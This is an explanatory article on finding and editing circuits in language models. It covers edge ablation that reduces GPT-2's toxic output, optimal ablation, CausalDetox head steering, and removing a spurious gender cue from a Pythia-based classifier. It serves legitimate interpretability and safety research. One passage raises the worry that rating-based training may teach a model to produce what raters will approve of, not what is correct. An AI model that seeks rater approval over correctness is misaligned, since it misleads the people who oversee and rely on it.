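# Editing and Ablating Discovered Circuits to Remove Unwanted Model Behaviours

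## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to remove a behaviour by editing one?

A circuit is the part of a neural network's computation that is causally responsible for one behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural subject. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Most of this work is on language models, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. This training can also produce unwanted behaviours that help with prediction, such as repeating insults or stereotypes about professions. Developers usually respond with more training, which can change any of the model's weights, the numbers set during the original training. In circuit editing, researchers find the circuit responsible for the unwanted behaviour and change only that circuit.

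### A transformer as a graph

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron), which works on each vector separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stressed that each of these components adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. They call the running total the residual stream, which at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks.

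So a head in layer 9 reads a sum, and a head in layer 2 supplied one of the terms. The two are in direct contact even though six layers lie between them. For any head in layer i,

input = token vector + outputs of all heads in layers before i + outputs of all MLP blocks in layers before i

This sum lets researchers draw the model as a graph. Each node is a unit of computation, here a head or an MLP block, and two extra nodes represent the model's input and output. An edge is the path by which one node's output reaches another, and any node can feed any later one. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the nodes and some of the edges between them.

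In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) drew GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this way. They got 158 nodes and 11,611 edges, one for every pair of nodes except heads in the same layer, which run in parallel and cannot use each other's output. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in the same model. Both counts are correct, but the second is larger because it gives a separate edge to each of a head's three inputs (the query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them). Other researchers draw finer graphs, with single neurons as nodes.

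To find out what an edge does, researchers ablate it, which means running the model with that edge disabled. They do this by replacing one term in the sum above for only one reading node. Ablating a whole node replaces its output for every later node, which is cruder because a single head often serves several purposes. Zero ablation replaces the term with zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a large sample of text. Some components never output anything near zero, so forcing them to zero can give later nodes an unusual input, and that alone can break the model. Li and colleagues argue that the average imitates missing information better, though they ran their experiments with both methods.

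### How automated discovery scores edges

The basic test is activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". The experimenter runs the singular prompt and saves the internal values, then runs the plural prompt with one edge's value replaced by the saved one. If the preference for "are" collapses, the edge matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and point out that it shows which values are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising patches values from the plural run into the singular run, and shows which values are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different answers about the same edge.

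ACDC, the program presented in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), repeats the noising test edge after edge and discards those with little effect. With tens of thousands of edges that is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment with an estimate:

score of an edge = (corrupted value − clean value) · gradient of the loss at the receiving node

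The gradient is the rate at which the loss, a measure of error, changes as the node's input changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The estimate fails where the loss is flat at the clean prompt, because a zero gradient makes an important edge look unimportant. EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that both methods need a corrupted prompt that lines up with each clean one. Such pairs are hard to write for a diffuse habit such as rudeness.

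Learned-mask methods train a mask over the edges instead of scoring them. Each edge gets a number between 0 (ablated) and 1 (intact), and gradient descent tunes these numbers while the model's weights stay frozen. A penalty favours small circuits. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses this approach.

Whatever the search method, the usual quality check is faithfulness. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task after every edge outside the circuit is ablated. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contained 1–2% of the model's edges and kept at least 85% of its performance. This check shows that the circuit suffices for the behaviour, but not that removing the circuit would remove the behaviour.

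### What counts as removal

Li and colleagues give a formal definition. They treat a behaviour as a probability distribution D over inputs and their continuations, on which the model M has low loss: L(M, D) < K for some threshold K. Low loss on insults means that the model finds insults likely. Two behaviours are disjoint if their total variation distance is 1, which is to say that no example with any probability under one has any under the other. Removing D means producing an edited model N such that

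L(N, D) > K, and L(N, D′) ≤ L(M, D′) for every behaviour D′ disjoint from D.

The first condition is efficacy, or how much the edit reduces the unwanted behaviour. The reduction should hold across the whole input distribution, so a fair test uses inputs that were not used to make the edit. The second condition is specificity, or how far the edit leaves everything else unchanged.

Nobody can check "every behaviour D′", so experiments use stand-ins such as ordinary web text or a standard language-model benchmark. Many wanted behaviours also overlap the unwanted one. For example, a model that explains why a slur is offensive has to handle the slur, but the definition does not protect behaviours that share examples with D. High loss also does not guarantee good behaviour, since a model that answers every hostile prompt with gibberish easily meets the first condition.

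In practice the editor works with two collections of examples. The forget set holds cases the model should no longer handle as before, and the retain set holds cases on which it should stay the same. The search or the training then minimises

loss on the retain set − α × loss on the forget set

where α sets how much weight removal gets against preservation. Li and colleagues used samples of web text for the retaining half, and warn that such text probably contains some of the unwanted behaviour too. The objective then pulls both ways on the same kind of example.

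Their definition measures the edited model only once, straight after the edit, so it doesn't cover whether the removal holds under reworded prompts, later training or inspection of the model's internals. An edit can stop a model from stating a fact while the fact remains readable in its activations, the values that its nodes compute on a given input. A relearning test checks for such leftovers by retraining the edited model on a little related data. If the removed behaviour or knowledge returns much faster than a model that never had it could learn it, the edit probably hid it rather than removed it.

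### Sufficient circuits and cuts

A hypothetical model has four nodes: an input, two heads A and B, and an output. Each head sends a signal of 1 on a hostile prompt and 0 on any other prompt. The output node computes min(1, A + B), and a value of 1 makes the model write an insult. Four edges connect the nodes, forming two parallel paths from input to output.

| Edges set to zero | Signal from A | Signal from B | Insult? |
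|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Input→A and A→output | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Input→B and B→output | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A→output and B→output | 0 | 0 | No |

Suppose a discovery method returns the path through A. The circuit passes the faithfulness check perfectly, because with everything else ablated the output is still 1. It is also as small as a faithful circuit can be here. Yet ablating it changes nothing, since B alone is enough. To stop the insult one needs a cut, a set of edges whose removal stops the behaviour, and in this model a cut must take at least one edge from each path. The cut in the last row could not produce an insult on its own, because neither head in it receives anything from the input. (Mean ablation would do the job less cleanly. If one training prompt in ten is hostile, each head's average is 0.1, and the cut leaves the output at 0.2.)

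The search methods can go wrong on this model in different ways. A greedy search like ACDC tests A→output, finds that removing it changes nothing, and discards it. B→output is then essential, so the search keeps it. Testing the edges in the other order gives the other circuit. Plain EAP scores both edges at zero because the output is saturated at A + B = 2, where its gradient is zero. EAP-IG can detect both edges. If the signals grow in proportion as the input moves from the neutral prompt to the hostile one, the gradient is 1 at the first two of the five blends and 0 at the rest, so both edges score 0.4. A later pruning step that favours small faithful circuits could still discard one of them.

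Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out the general rule in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They describe the toy's output as an OR gate, where any one input is enough, and contrast it with an AND gate, which needs all its inputs. The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest set of edges whose removal breaks the task contains every OR edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Noising alone cannot recover a complete OR gate, so they add denoising to the search. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, ablating circuits from the combined search did more damage than ablating circuits of the same size from noising alone, and the gap was widest for EAP.

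Trained models contain something like the toy's OR gates, in the form of backup heads that take over when the usual head is ablated. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern in GPT-2 that parallel paths do not explain. The task was to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The paper describes two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share only 96 edges. GPT-2 got every test sentence right using either circuit alone, with all other edges set to zero. Removing either circuit lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly a coin toss, whereas in the toy the remaining path would have preserved the behaviour. The search had rewarded this drop in accuracy as well as faithfulness, so each circuit was also a cut.

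The same experimenters isolated three edges that form a single chain from the input through the first MLP block and a late attention head to the output. Ablating any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but ablating any two reduced it to about 31%. An editor who tested the edges one at a time would have missed all three.

A behaviour usually has more than one circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Repeated runs under the same conditions produced circuits with different edges that did the same job. A circuit found for a behaviour is therefore one sample from a set of interchangeable circuits, and only ablating it can establish whether its removal removes the behaviour.

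### Three kinds of edit

An editor can ablate edges or features every time the model runs, using a stored mask and leaving the weights unchanged. Li and colleagues learn such a mask directly from a forget set and a retain set, with a penalty on the number of ablated edges. They search for edges to ablate without first finding a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour. Ablating 12 edges was enough to make GPT-2 small noticeably less toxic.

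A different approach relies on a person to judge which parts of a circuit to remove. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. These directions, called SAE features, often have a meaning people can understand. Researchers can build a circuit whose nodes are SAE features, look at the texts on which each feature is active, and delete the features that should not affect the task, such as a feature for gender in a model meant to recognise professions. They choose what to delete based on what each feature appears to mean, which a score for its effect does not show.

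Circuit-restricted fine-tuning changes only the weights that belong to the circuit. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply it to models that comply with harmful requests. They use EAP-IG to score the output channels of the MLP blocks. Each channel corresponds to one column of a weight matrix, so the important channels identify which weights to train. They set the gradient of every other weight to zero during training, so under 5% of the parameters can change. The result is an ordinary model file that needs no mask at run time. An ablation can only withhold information from later nodes, whereas fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, and restricting it to the circuit's weights does not limit what the model learns.

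*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to push its internal representations of harmful output away from their original direction. Despite its name, this method does not cut a discovered circuit.

### Baselines and the matched control

A circuit edit is worth the trouble only if it beats simpler methods, such as full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights on the combined forget-and-retain objective. A fair comparison must include the retain half, because fine-tuning without it is a weak baseline. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reports that training only to raise the loss on toxic text reduced toxic output but ruined the model's performance on ordinary text.

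LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model uses W + BA. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank-8 correction, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. LoRA also trains few parameters, but it spreads the change over whole matrices without first locating the behaviour.

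Task arithmetic trains the model towards the unwanted behaviour and then subtracts what it learned:

edited weights = original weights − λ × (weights after training on the bad behaviour − original weights)

The number λ sets the strength of the subtraction. In GPT-2 Large, subtraction cut toxic generations from 4.8% to 0.8% with little damage to ordinary text, according to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as an effective way to remove toxic behaviour. But *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), which proposes a refinement of the method, found that plain subtraction could not make the newer Llama-2-7B less toxic without hurting its reasoning and general knowledge.

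Beating all three baselines would still not prove that the circuit mattered. Perhaps any small edit of that size would have done as well. A matched control tests this by applying the same edit to the same number and kind of randomly chosen components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build one for node ablation. They draw random nodes from outside the circuit, with the same count and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and compute

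necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

Suppose a model scores 90% intact, 30% without its circuit, and 75% without random nodes of the same number and kind. The circuit's necessity is 0.5, and 15 of the 60 points lost by removing it would also be lost by removing the random nodes. Matching the kind of node matters because circuits contain different proportions of each kind than the whole model does. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the nodes but up to 41% of a circuit, so a control matched on number alone would consist almost entirely of attention heads.

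For weight edits, the equivalent is to train the same number of weights of the same type, chosen at random. Kasliwal and colleagues come close with a version of their method that trains the MLP output weights without the circuit mask. This version trains the same type of weight as the circuit edit, but many more of them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of choosing the right weights from the effect of changing fewer.

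## How does ablating edges work, and how much toxic text did it prevent?

In 2023, Li and colleagues used a method they call targeted edge ablation to make GPT-2 small, an old and weak model even then, produce fewer insults and slurs. The experiment is still worth studying because it measured both efficacy and specificity and compared the edit with three kinds of training, although the result is now outdated as a way of detoxifying language models.

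### Learning which edges to ablate

Even if an editor knew in advance that ablating 12 of GPT-2 small's 11,611 edges would be enough, there would be about 10^40 sets of 12 to choose from. Li and colleagues get around this by allowing partial ablation during the search. Each edge has a mask weight w between 0 and 1, and the receiving node gets

w·v + (1 − w)·μ

where v is the sending node's actual output and μ is the replacement value, which is either zero or that node's average output. Both are vectors, and the formula applies to each number in them. If a number in v is 3.0 and its average is 0.5, a mask weight of 0.8 gives 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5. A mask weight of 1 leaves the value at 3.0. A mask weight of 0 ablates the edge, and the receiving node then gets 0.5 on every prompt.

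Because the blend changes smoothly with w, gradient descent can tune all the mask weights at once. Every mask weight starts at 1, and training minimises

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ(t) × penalty for ablated edges

The first two terms are the usual retain and forget terms, and λ(t) is the penalty for ablating an edge at training time t. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and α is 0.2. If ablating an edge raises the loss on toxic text by 0.08 and the loss on ordinary text by 0.002, the net gain is 0.2 × 0.08 − 0.002 = 0.014. This exceeds the penalty, so the edge stays ablated. If the loss on toxic text rose by only 0.05, the net gain would be 0.008 and training would restore the edge.

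The penalty rises throughout training, following the schedule λ(t) = (t − 20)/10,000. Li and colleagues found that a rising penalty encouraged the search to first find a set of ablations that removes the behaviour, and then trim it.

The penalty they print for GPT-2 is the sum of all the mask weights, which seems to have the wrong sign. An intact edge has a mask weight of 1, so this sum would penalise intact edges and push the search towards ablating everything. In a footnote they describe the penalty as discouraging large sets of ablated edges, and for another experiment they print it as the sum of √(1 − w), which is zero when every edge is intact. They probably meant the sum of (1 − w) here. That would also explain the −20 in the schedule, which makes the penalty's coefficient negative until t = 20, so the penalty would reward ablating edges at first and discourage it only later.

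When training ends, most mask weights may still be fractions. Li and colleagues choose a threshold, ablate every edge with a mask weight at or below it, and restore the others completely, so the finished model differs slightly from the one they trained.

They expected a mask to do better than fine-tuning because it has much less room to memorise. The retain set also contains some toxic passages, so a flexible enough model can satisfy both terms by memorising the particular posts in the forget set and doing badly on exactly those, while predicting all other toxic text as before. Fine-tuning GPT-2 small adjusts about 124 million weights, whereas the mask only selects which of 11,611 edges to switch off.

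### What the edits did to GPT-2

For the forget set, Li and colleagues took posts from the Politically Incorrect board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They used only posts that Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, scored above 0.9 out of 1. The retain set was 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They trained one mask with zero ablation and α = 0.2, which ablated 12 edges, and another with mean ablation and α = 0.15, which ablated 84.

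The researchers tested the edited models by prompting them with toxic text and scoring the completions with Detoxify, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. They also measured the models' loss on toxic text and web text held back from training. The "worst prompts" below are those for which the original model's completion scored above 0.9.

| Model | Toxicity of completions | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after toxic text |
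|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges, zero ablation | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges, mean ablation | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

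Joint fine-tuning is full fine-tuning on both the forget set and the retain set, while gradient ascent leaves out the retain set.

Ablating 12 edges lowered average toxicity by 28% and barely worsened predictions on web text. Ablating 84 edges lowered toxicity by 38% and improved predictions on web text, presumably because the objective also favours ablations that improve them. The two masks differ in size, replacement value and α, so it is unclear which difference made the larger mask more effective.

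The drops on the worst prompts are larger still (40% for 12 edges and 53% for 84), but they overstate the effect of every edit. Li and colleagues selected those prompts because the original model had scored above 0.9 on them, and almost any disturbance that changed the completions would lower such an extreme average. They did not ablate 12 random edges as a control, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to the choice of edges.

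Joint fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic completions and slightly lowered the loss on ordinary web text, so it looks better than either mask on those two measures alone. However, it made the model much worse at predicting web text that follows toxic text. The loss there rose from 4.617 to 7.402, which in the usual natural-log units means that the model gives the correct next token about a sixteenth of its former probability. With 12 edges ablated, the loss rose only to 4.623. This difference matters because a deployed model has to respond sensibly to someone who has just been abusive.

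There is also reason to doubt the toxicity score of 0.009. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, and the fine-tuned model does worse than that on toxic text. Detoxify does not measure whether a completion makes sense, so some of the near-zero score may come from nonsense. The gradient ascent model is an extreme case, since it does worse than uniform guessing even on plain web text.

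Task arithmetic did worse than ablating the 12 edges on toxicity and on both measures of web text, but it did better on toxic text loss. It raised that loss to 5.357, compared with 5.027 for the 12 edges, and under Li and colleagues' definition of removal, a higher loss is better. This contradicts their claim that the 12 edges beat task arithmetic on every measure of efficacy and specificity.

### Less toxic output, much the same predictions

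By that definition, neither mask removed the behaviour. The edited model's loss should exceed a threshold K, and 5 is the natural choice because Li and colleagues count a loss below 5 as low. On the toxic samples where the original model's loss was below 5, its loss averaged 4.435. Ablating 12 edges raised the average to 4.486, and ablating 84 raised it to 4.470. Across all the toxic text, ablating 84 edges lowered the loss, so the edited model predicts 4chan posts slightly better than the original does.

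Joint fine-tuning easily meets this condition, with a loss of 13.020 on the same samples, but fails the other because of its results on web text that follows toxic text. None of the five edits meets both conditions.

The masks could lower toxicity so much with so little effect on the loss because the two measures weight words differently. Most words in a hateful post are ordinary ones, and the loss averages over all of them. Suppose a post has 40 tokens and one is a slur. If an edit cuts the slur's probability to a tenth, the average loss on the post rises by only 0.06. The same edit could change the completions a lot, since the model would choose the slur far less often. Ablating the 12 edges raised the loss by 0.073, which is equally compatible with strong suppression of a few words and a slight drop in the probability of every word. Li and colleagues did not break the loss down by token.

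Either way, the masks changed what GPT-2 writes more than what it can predict. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants fewer insults in the output, but it is weaker evidence that the edit disabled the circuit behind the behaviour. Li and colleagues did not retrain the edited model to see whether the toxicity returned.

### Removing one digit from a classifier

The method worked more completely on a much simpler network. Li and colleagues trained a classifier with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They tried to make it unable to recognise the digit 3, using only 30 examples of that digit. Each of the network's roughly 38,000 edges corresponds to one weight.

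Before training, they merged the ten digits into five pairs, with one output neuron per pair, so that the mask could not simply cut every edge into the output neuron for "3". That neuron also had to recognise the other digit in its pair, so the mask had to keep the edges used to recognise that digit.

This experiment penalises each edge by √(1 − w), where w is its mask weight. Half-ablating two edges gives a total penalty of 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41, while fully ablating one gives 1. With a plain sum of (1 − w), the penalty would be 1 in both cases. The square root therefore pushes mask weights towards 0 or 1, so the final rounding changes them less.

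The mask ablated 400 edges. Accuracy on new images of "3" fell from nearly perfect to 21%, where chance is 20%, and accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%. Li and colleagues call this a modest success, which seems fair because the edit generalised from 30 examples to new images, though errors on the other digits roughly tripled. The edit came far closer to removing the behaviour here than in GPT-2. But a digit is a much better-defined target than toxicity, and a network this small has few other paths that could produce the same behaviour.

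Li and colleagues name several limits of their work. They could have used stronger baselines, other ways of learning a mask, and a finer graph that splits each head into its query, key and value inputs. They were also unsure about the replacement values, since even an average can produce a combination of inputs that later nodes never received in training.

### A better replacement value

Maximilian Li and the statistician Lucas Janson took up this last problem in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They separate two ways in which ablation can harm a model. Deletion removes information that later nodes need, while spoofing gives those nodes a replacement value that misleads them. Suppose a head outputs 2 on some prompts and 8 on the rest. Its average might be 5, a value it never produces, and the layers that read it may react in ways unrelated to the missing information.

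An experimenter who wants to know how much a node matters wants to measure deletion alone. Li and Janson therefore replace the node's output with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the node fixed at a, intact model)

Here L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's, and the average is over prompts from the task. They call this optimal ablation. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the node's mean and improve it by gradient descent. For edges, they use one constant per sending node, and every ablated edge from that node carries it.

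Among replacements that ignore the prompt, none can do less damage on average. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant. Resample ablation, which inserts the node's output on some other randomly chosen prompt, uses a random mixture of constants. The expected damage from a mixture is the average of the damage from its members, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. (In practice gradient descent only approximates the best constant.)

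Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with the "Mary and John" task. For the median head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The optimal constant contains no information about the prompt, so the extra damage from the older methods must come from spoofing. Spoofing therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of the median component's apparent importance under zero ablation.

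Li and colleagues ablated the 12 edges with zeros, so some of the drop in toxicity might have come from feeding later nodes strange values rather than from withholding information about hostile prompts. The model performed only slightly worse on web text, which suggests that the zeros did not disturb it much in general, but this doesn't rule out a disturbance specific to toxic prompts.

Optimal ablation would also need some adapting to be used for removal. The constant a* keeps the ablated model's behaviour as close to the original's as possible, which is the wrong goal on a forget set. An editor could instead choose constants that preserve behaviour only on the retain set. If the editor also tuned them to raise the loss on the forget set, the edit would do more than remove information, because each constant would also push later nodes in a chosen direction.

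Li and Janson did not try to remove unwanted behaviours this way, and they leave open whether better localisation helps with editing. They also warn that well-chosen constants may activate a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task.

Li and Janson also improve the search for a mask. Mask weights tuned directly can get stuck at fractions, so they keep a probability for each edge instead, and repeatedly sample whether the edge is intact, ablated or partly ablated. With this method they found a circuit of 385 edges for the "Mary and John" task. The smallest circuit of similar quality from ACDC, the greedy search, had about twice as many. They used the method here to find a sufficient circuit and did not use it to look for a cut.

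### CausalDetox chooses attention heads

More recent work on toxicity uses larger models and often steers parts of the model instead of cutting them. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, about sixty times the size of GPT-2 small. It works with whole attention heads, and a model of this size typically has 1,024 of them.

They rank the heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a quantity from the theory of causation:

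PNS = probability that the text is toxic with the feature present and would not be toxic without it

If, out of 100 prompts, a model writes toxic text on 40 whether or not a certain head is active, on 20 only if it is active, and on 5 only if it is inactive, the head's PNS is 20/100, or 0.20. The 40 prompts don't add to the PNS, so a head with a perfect backup would have a PNS of zero even if it normally produces the toxic text. In principle, PNS can therefore miss parallel paths, just as testing edges one at a time can.

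In a neural network one could run both cases by ablating each head in turn. Wang and colleagues instead estimate a lower bound from recorded activations. They fit a linear model that predicts whether a sentence is toxic from two things: the head's output, and a 32-number summary of all the heads' activations. The summary stands in for the topic and style of the sentence, which influence every head at once. If a is the head's contribution to the prediction for one sentence and b is the summary's contribution, both measured from their averages, then

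score of a head = sum over sentences of (a² + 2ab) ÷ 2σ²

where σ² is the variance that the linear model leaves unexplained. The ranking takes about six seconds once the activations are recorded. But it contains no intervention, so a high score is causal only under the statistical assumptions, and Wang and colleagues say that they do not claim a full causal identification. They tested the chosen heads separately, by ablating them.

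Their main point of comparison is inference-time intervention (ITI), an earlier method that picks the heads from which a simple classifier can best tell toxic from non-toxic text. Both methods then steer the chosen heads while the model runs:

new output = old output + strength × spread × (average output on non-toxic text − average output on toxic text)

The spread is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. Since the steering is the same, the comparison mainly tests the choice of heads.

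Computing the direction requires pairs of sentences that say the same thing, one toxic and one not. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of such pairs, ParaTox, by having the language model Vicuna-13B paraphrase sentences from the ToxiGen and Implicit Hate datasets. They also used ParaDetox, an older dataset in which people rewrote toxic sentences politely.

They add two interventions of their own. Local steering computes a new direction for each prompt from the most similar sentence pairs, because a racist generalisation and a personal insult may need different corrections. PNS-guided fine-tuning changes the weights of the chosen heads to increase their PNS, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. This objective is curious because it ties the heads more closely to toxicity without directly penalising toxic output. It aims to concentrate toxicity in a few heads,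 where steering can reach it.

### How well CausalDetox worked

Wang and colleagues tested the most variants on LLaMA-3-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, with ToxiGen prompts. Each edit below affects 36 heads, and all steering has strength 5. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on the generated text, so higher values mean less predictable text. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated fluency from 0 to 2.

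| Edit to LLaMA-3-8B | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 13.0 | 1.50 |
| Ablate heads chosen by classifier | 0.239 | 30.5 | 1.53 |
| Ablate heads chosen by PNS | 0.209 | 16.1 | 1.56 |
| Steer heads chosen by classifier (ITI) | 0.208 | 19.4 | 1.49 |
| Steer heads chosen by PNS | 0.183 | 13.0 | 1.74 |
| Local steering, random heads | 0.245 | 14.9 | 1.36 |
| Local steering, heads chosen by PNS | 0.173 | 14.8 | 1.69 |
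| Fine-tune heads chosen by PNS | 0.231 | 13.6 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tune and steer heads chosen by PNS | 0.169 | 13.0 | 1.40 |

The random heads are a matched control for local steering. Steering them reduced toxicity by 2%, while steering the PNS heads reduced it by 31%, so the choice of heads matters here.

The ablation rows are closest to what Li and colleagues did. Ablating the PNS heads achieved about 60% of the reduction that steering them did, and made the text somewhat less natural, as measured by perplexity. At least in this model, pushing a head's output towards its polite value works better than removing the output.

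PNS selection gave lower toxicity than ITI in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. The largest gap was 5.3 percentage points, for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox (0.381 against 0.435). In about half of the combinations, the gap is smaller than the spread Wang and colleagues report for the scores, so the consistency is more convincing than the size of any single gain. The steering directions also worked on other data. Directions computed on ToxiGen reduced LLaMA's toxicity on Implicit Hate from 0.299 to 0.216, almost as much as directions computed on Implicit Hate itself.

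Other checks give less support. Human raters marked 24.0% of the original LLaMA completions as toxic, 20.3% under ITI and 18.4% under PNS steering. With only 60 prompts, the difference between the two methods is about one completion. Two of the paper's authors did the rating, though they did not know which method had produced which text. On the larger Vicuna-13B, the best of four steering settings lowered toxicity only from 0.213 to 0.204.

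Stronger steering lowers toxicity further but makes the text much less fluent. Steering 72 of LLaMA's heads on ParaDetox at strength 10 instead of 5 cut toxicity from 0.323 to 0.011, but fluency fell from 1.28 to 0.45 and perplexity rose from 14 to 30. In Mistral-7B, steering 18 heads at strength 5 lowered toxicity to 0.046, with fluency at 0.30. A fluency rating of 0 means gibberish, so these near-zero toxicity scores are as suspect as the fine-tuned GPT-2's.

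Even at the recommended settings, steering lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points depending on the model. LLaMA's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 46.7%. Steering also doubled the time per prompt, from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds.

Fine-tuning avoids that delay, but it achieved little on its own. The lowest toxicity it reached was 0.220, with 18 heads. Wang and colleagues' plot of one head's activations suggests that the model still represents the difference between toxic and non-toxic sentences, and more sharply, since the two are further apart after fine-tuning than before. This conflicts with their description of fine-tuning as permanently unlearning toxicity.

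Steering 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B reduced toxicity by 23% to 28% in relative terms across the three datasets, close to the 28% that Li and colleagues got by ablating 12 edges in GPT-2 small. Both teams used Detoxify, but the prompts and models differ too much to rank the methods. Li and colleagues' method looked worst on raw toxicity when compared with fine-tuning the whole model on the same data. Wang and colleagues did not run this comparison. They tested only against the unedited model and ITI, so their results give no reason yet to prefer the edit to ordinary training.

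## How can a classifier be stopped from relying on spurious cues?

A spurious cue is something in the training data that correlates with the right answer but isn't part of the task. If all the nurses in the training data are women, a classifier meant to recognise nurses may learn to recognise women instead. The usual remedies need labelled examples that separate the cue from the answer, such as biographies of male nurses. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed such a cue without those examples by finding the classifier's circuit and deleting the parts they judged irrelevant to the task.

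### When gender predicts the label perfectly

They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Their training set, which they call the ambiguous set, contains only male professors and female nurses. Their balanced test set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

In the ambiguous set, the questions "Is this person a nurse?" and "Is this person a woman?" always have the same answer. A classifier can get a perfect training score by learning to answer either one, and more training on the same data cannot teach it which one its developer meant. Full fine-tuning has no data to separate the two, because any labelled example that could go into a forget set would also belong in the retain set.

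Marks and colleagues worry more broadly that people who train a language model by rating its answers may be unable to check the hardest ones. In that case, the training labels would not distinguish "this is correct" from "the rater will approve of this".

Their classifier uses Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers and 70 million parameters. It runs a biography through the first five layers, averages the residual stream over all the tokens, and passes the result to a linear classifier. Training on the ambiguous set updates only the linear classifier, not the language model.

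On the balanced set, this classifier named the right profession 61.9% of the time. The same outputs, read as guesses about gender, were right 87.4% of the time. For a male professor or a female nurse, an output is either right about both or wrong about both. For a female professor or a male nurse, it is right about exactly one. It follows that

profession accuracy + gender accuracy = 50% + accuracy on the two groups seen in training

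The original classifier therefore scored 99.3% on the groups in its training data and about 24.5% on the other two. It classified roughly three in four female professors as nurses, and three in four male nurses as professors.

### SAE features and the error term

To find out what the classifier relies on, Marks and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. Each SAE splits an activation vector into

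activation = sum of (strength of each feature × its direction) + constant + error

Each Pythia-70M vector has 512 numbers, and each SAE has 32,768 features for describing these vectors. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so only a small fraction of features are active on any one token.

The error is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues add it back, so the model behaves exactly as before until someone changes a feature. Suppose a vector consists of 3 times a "nursing" direction, 2 times a "woman" direction, and some error. Deleting the "woman" feature changes its strength from 2 to 0 and leaves the "nursing" feature and the error unchanged. If the error also contains information about gender, that information still reaches the later layers. In these SAEs the error accounts for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

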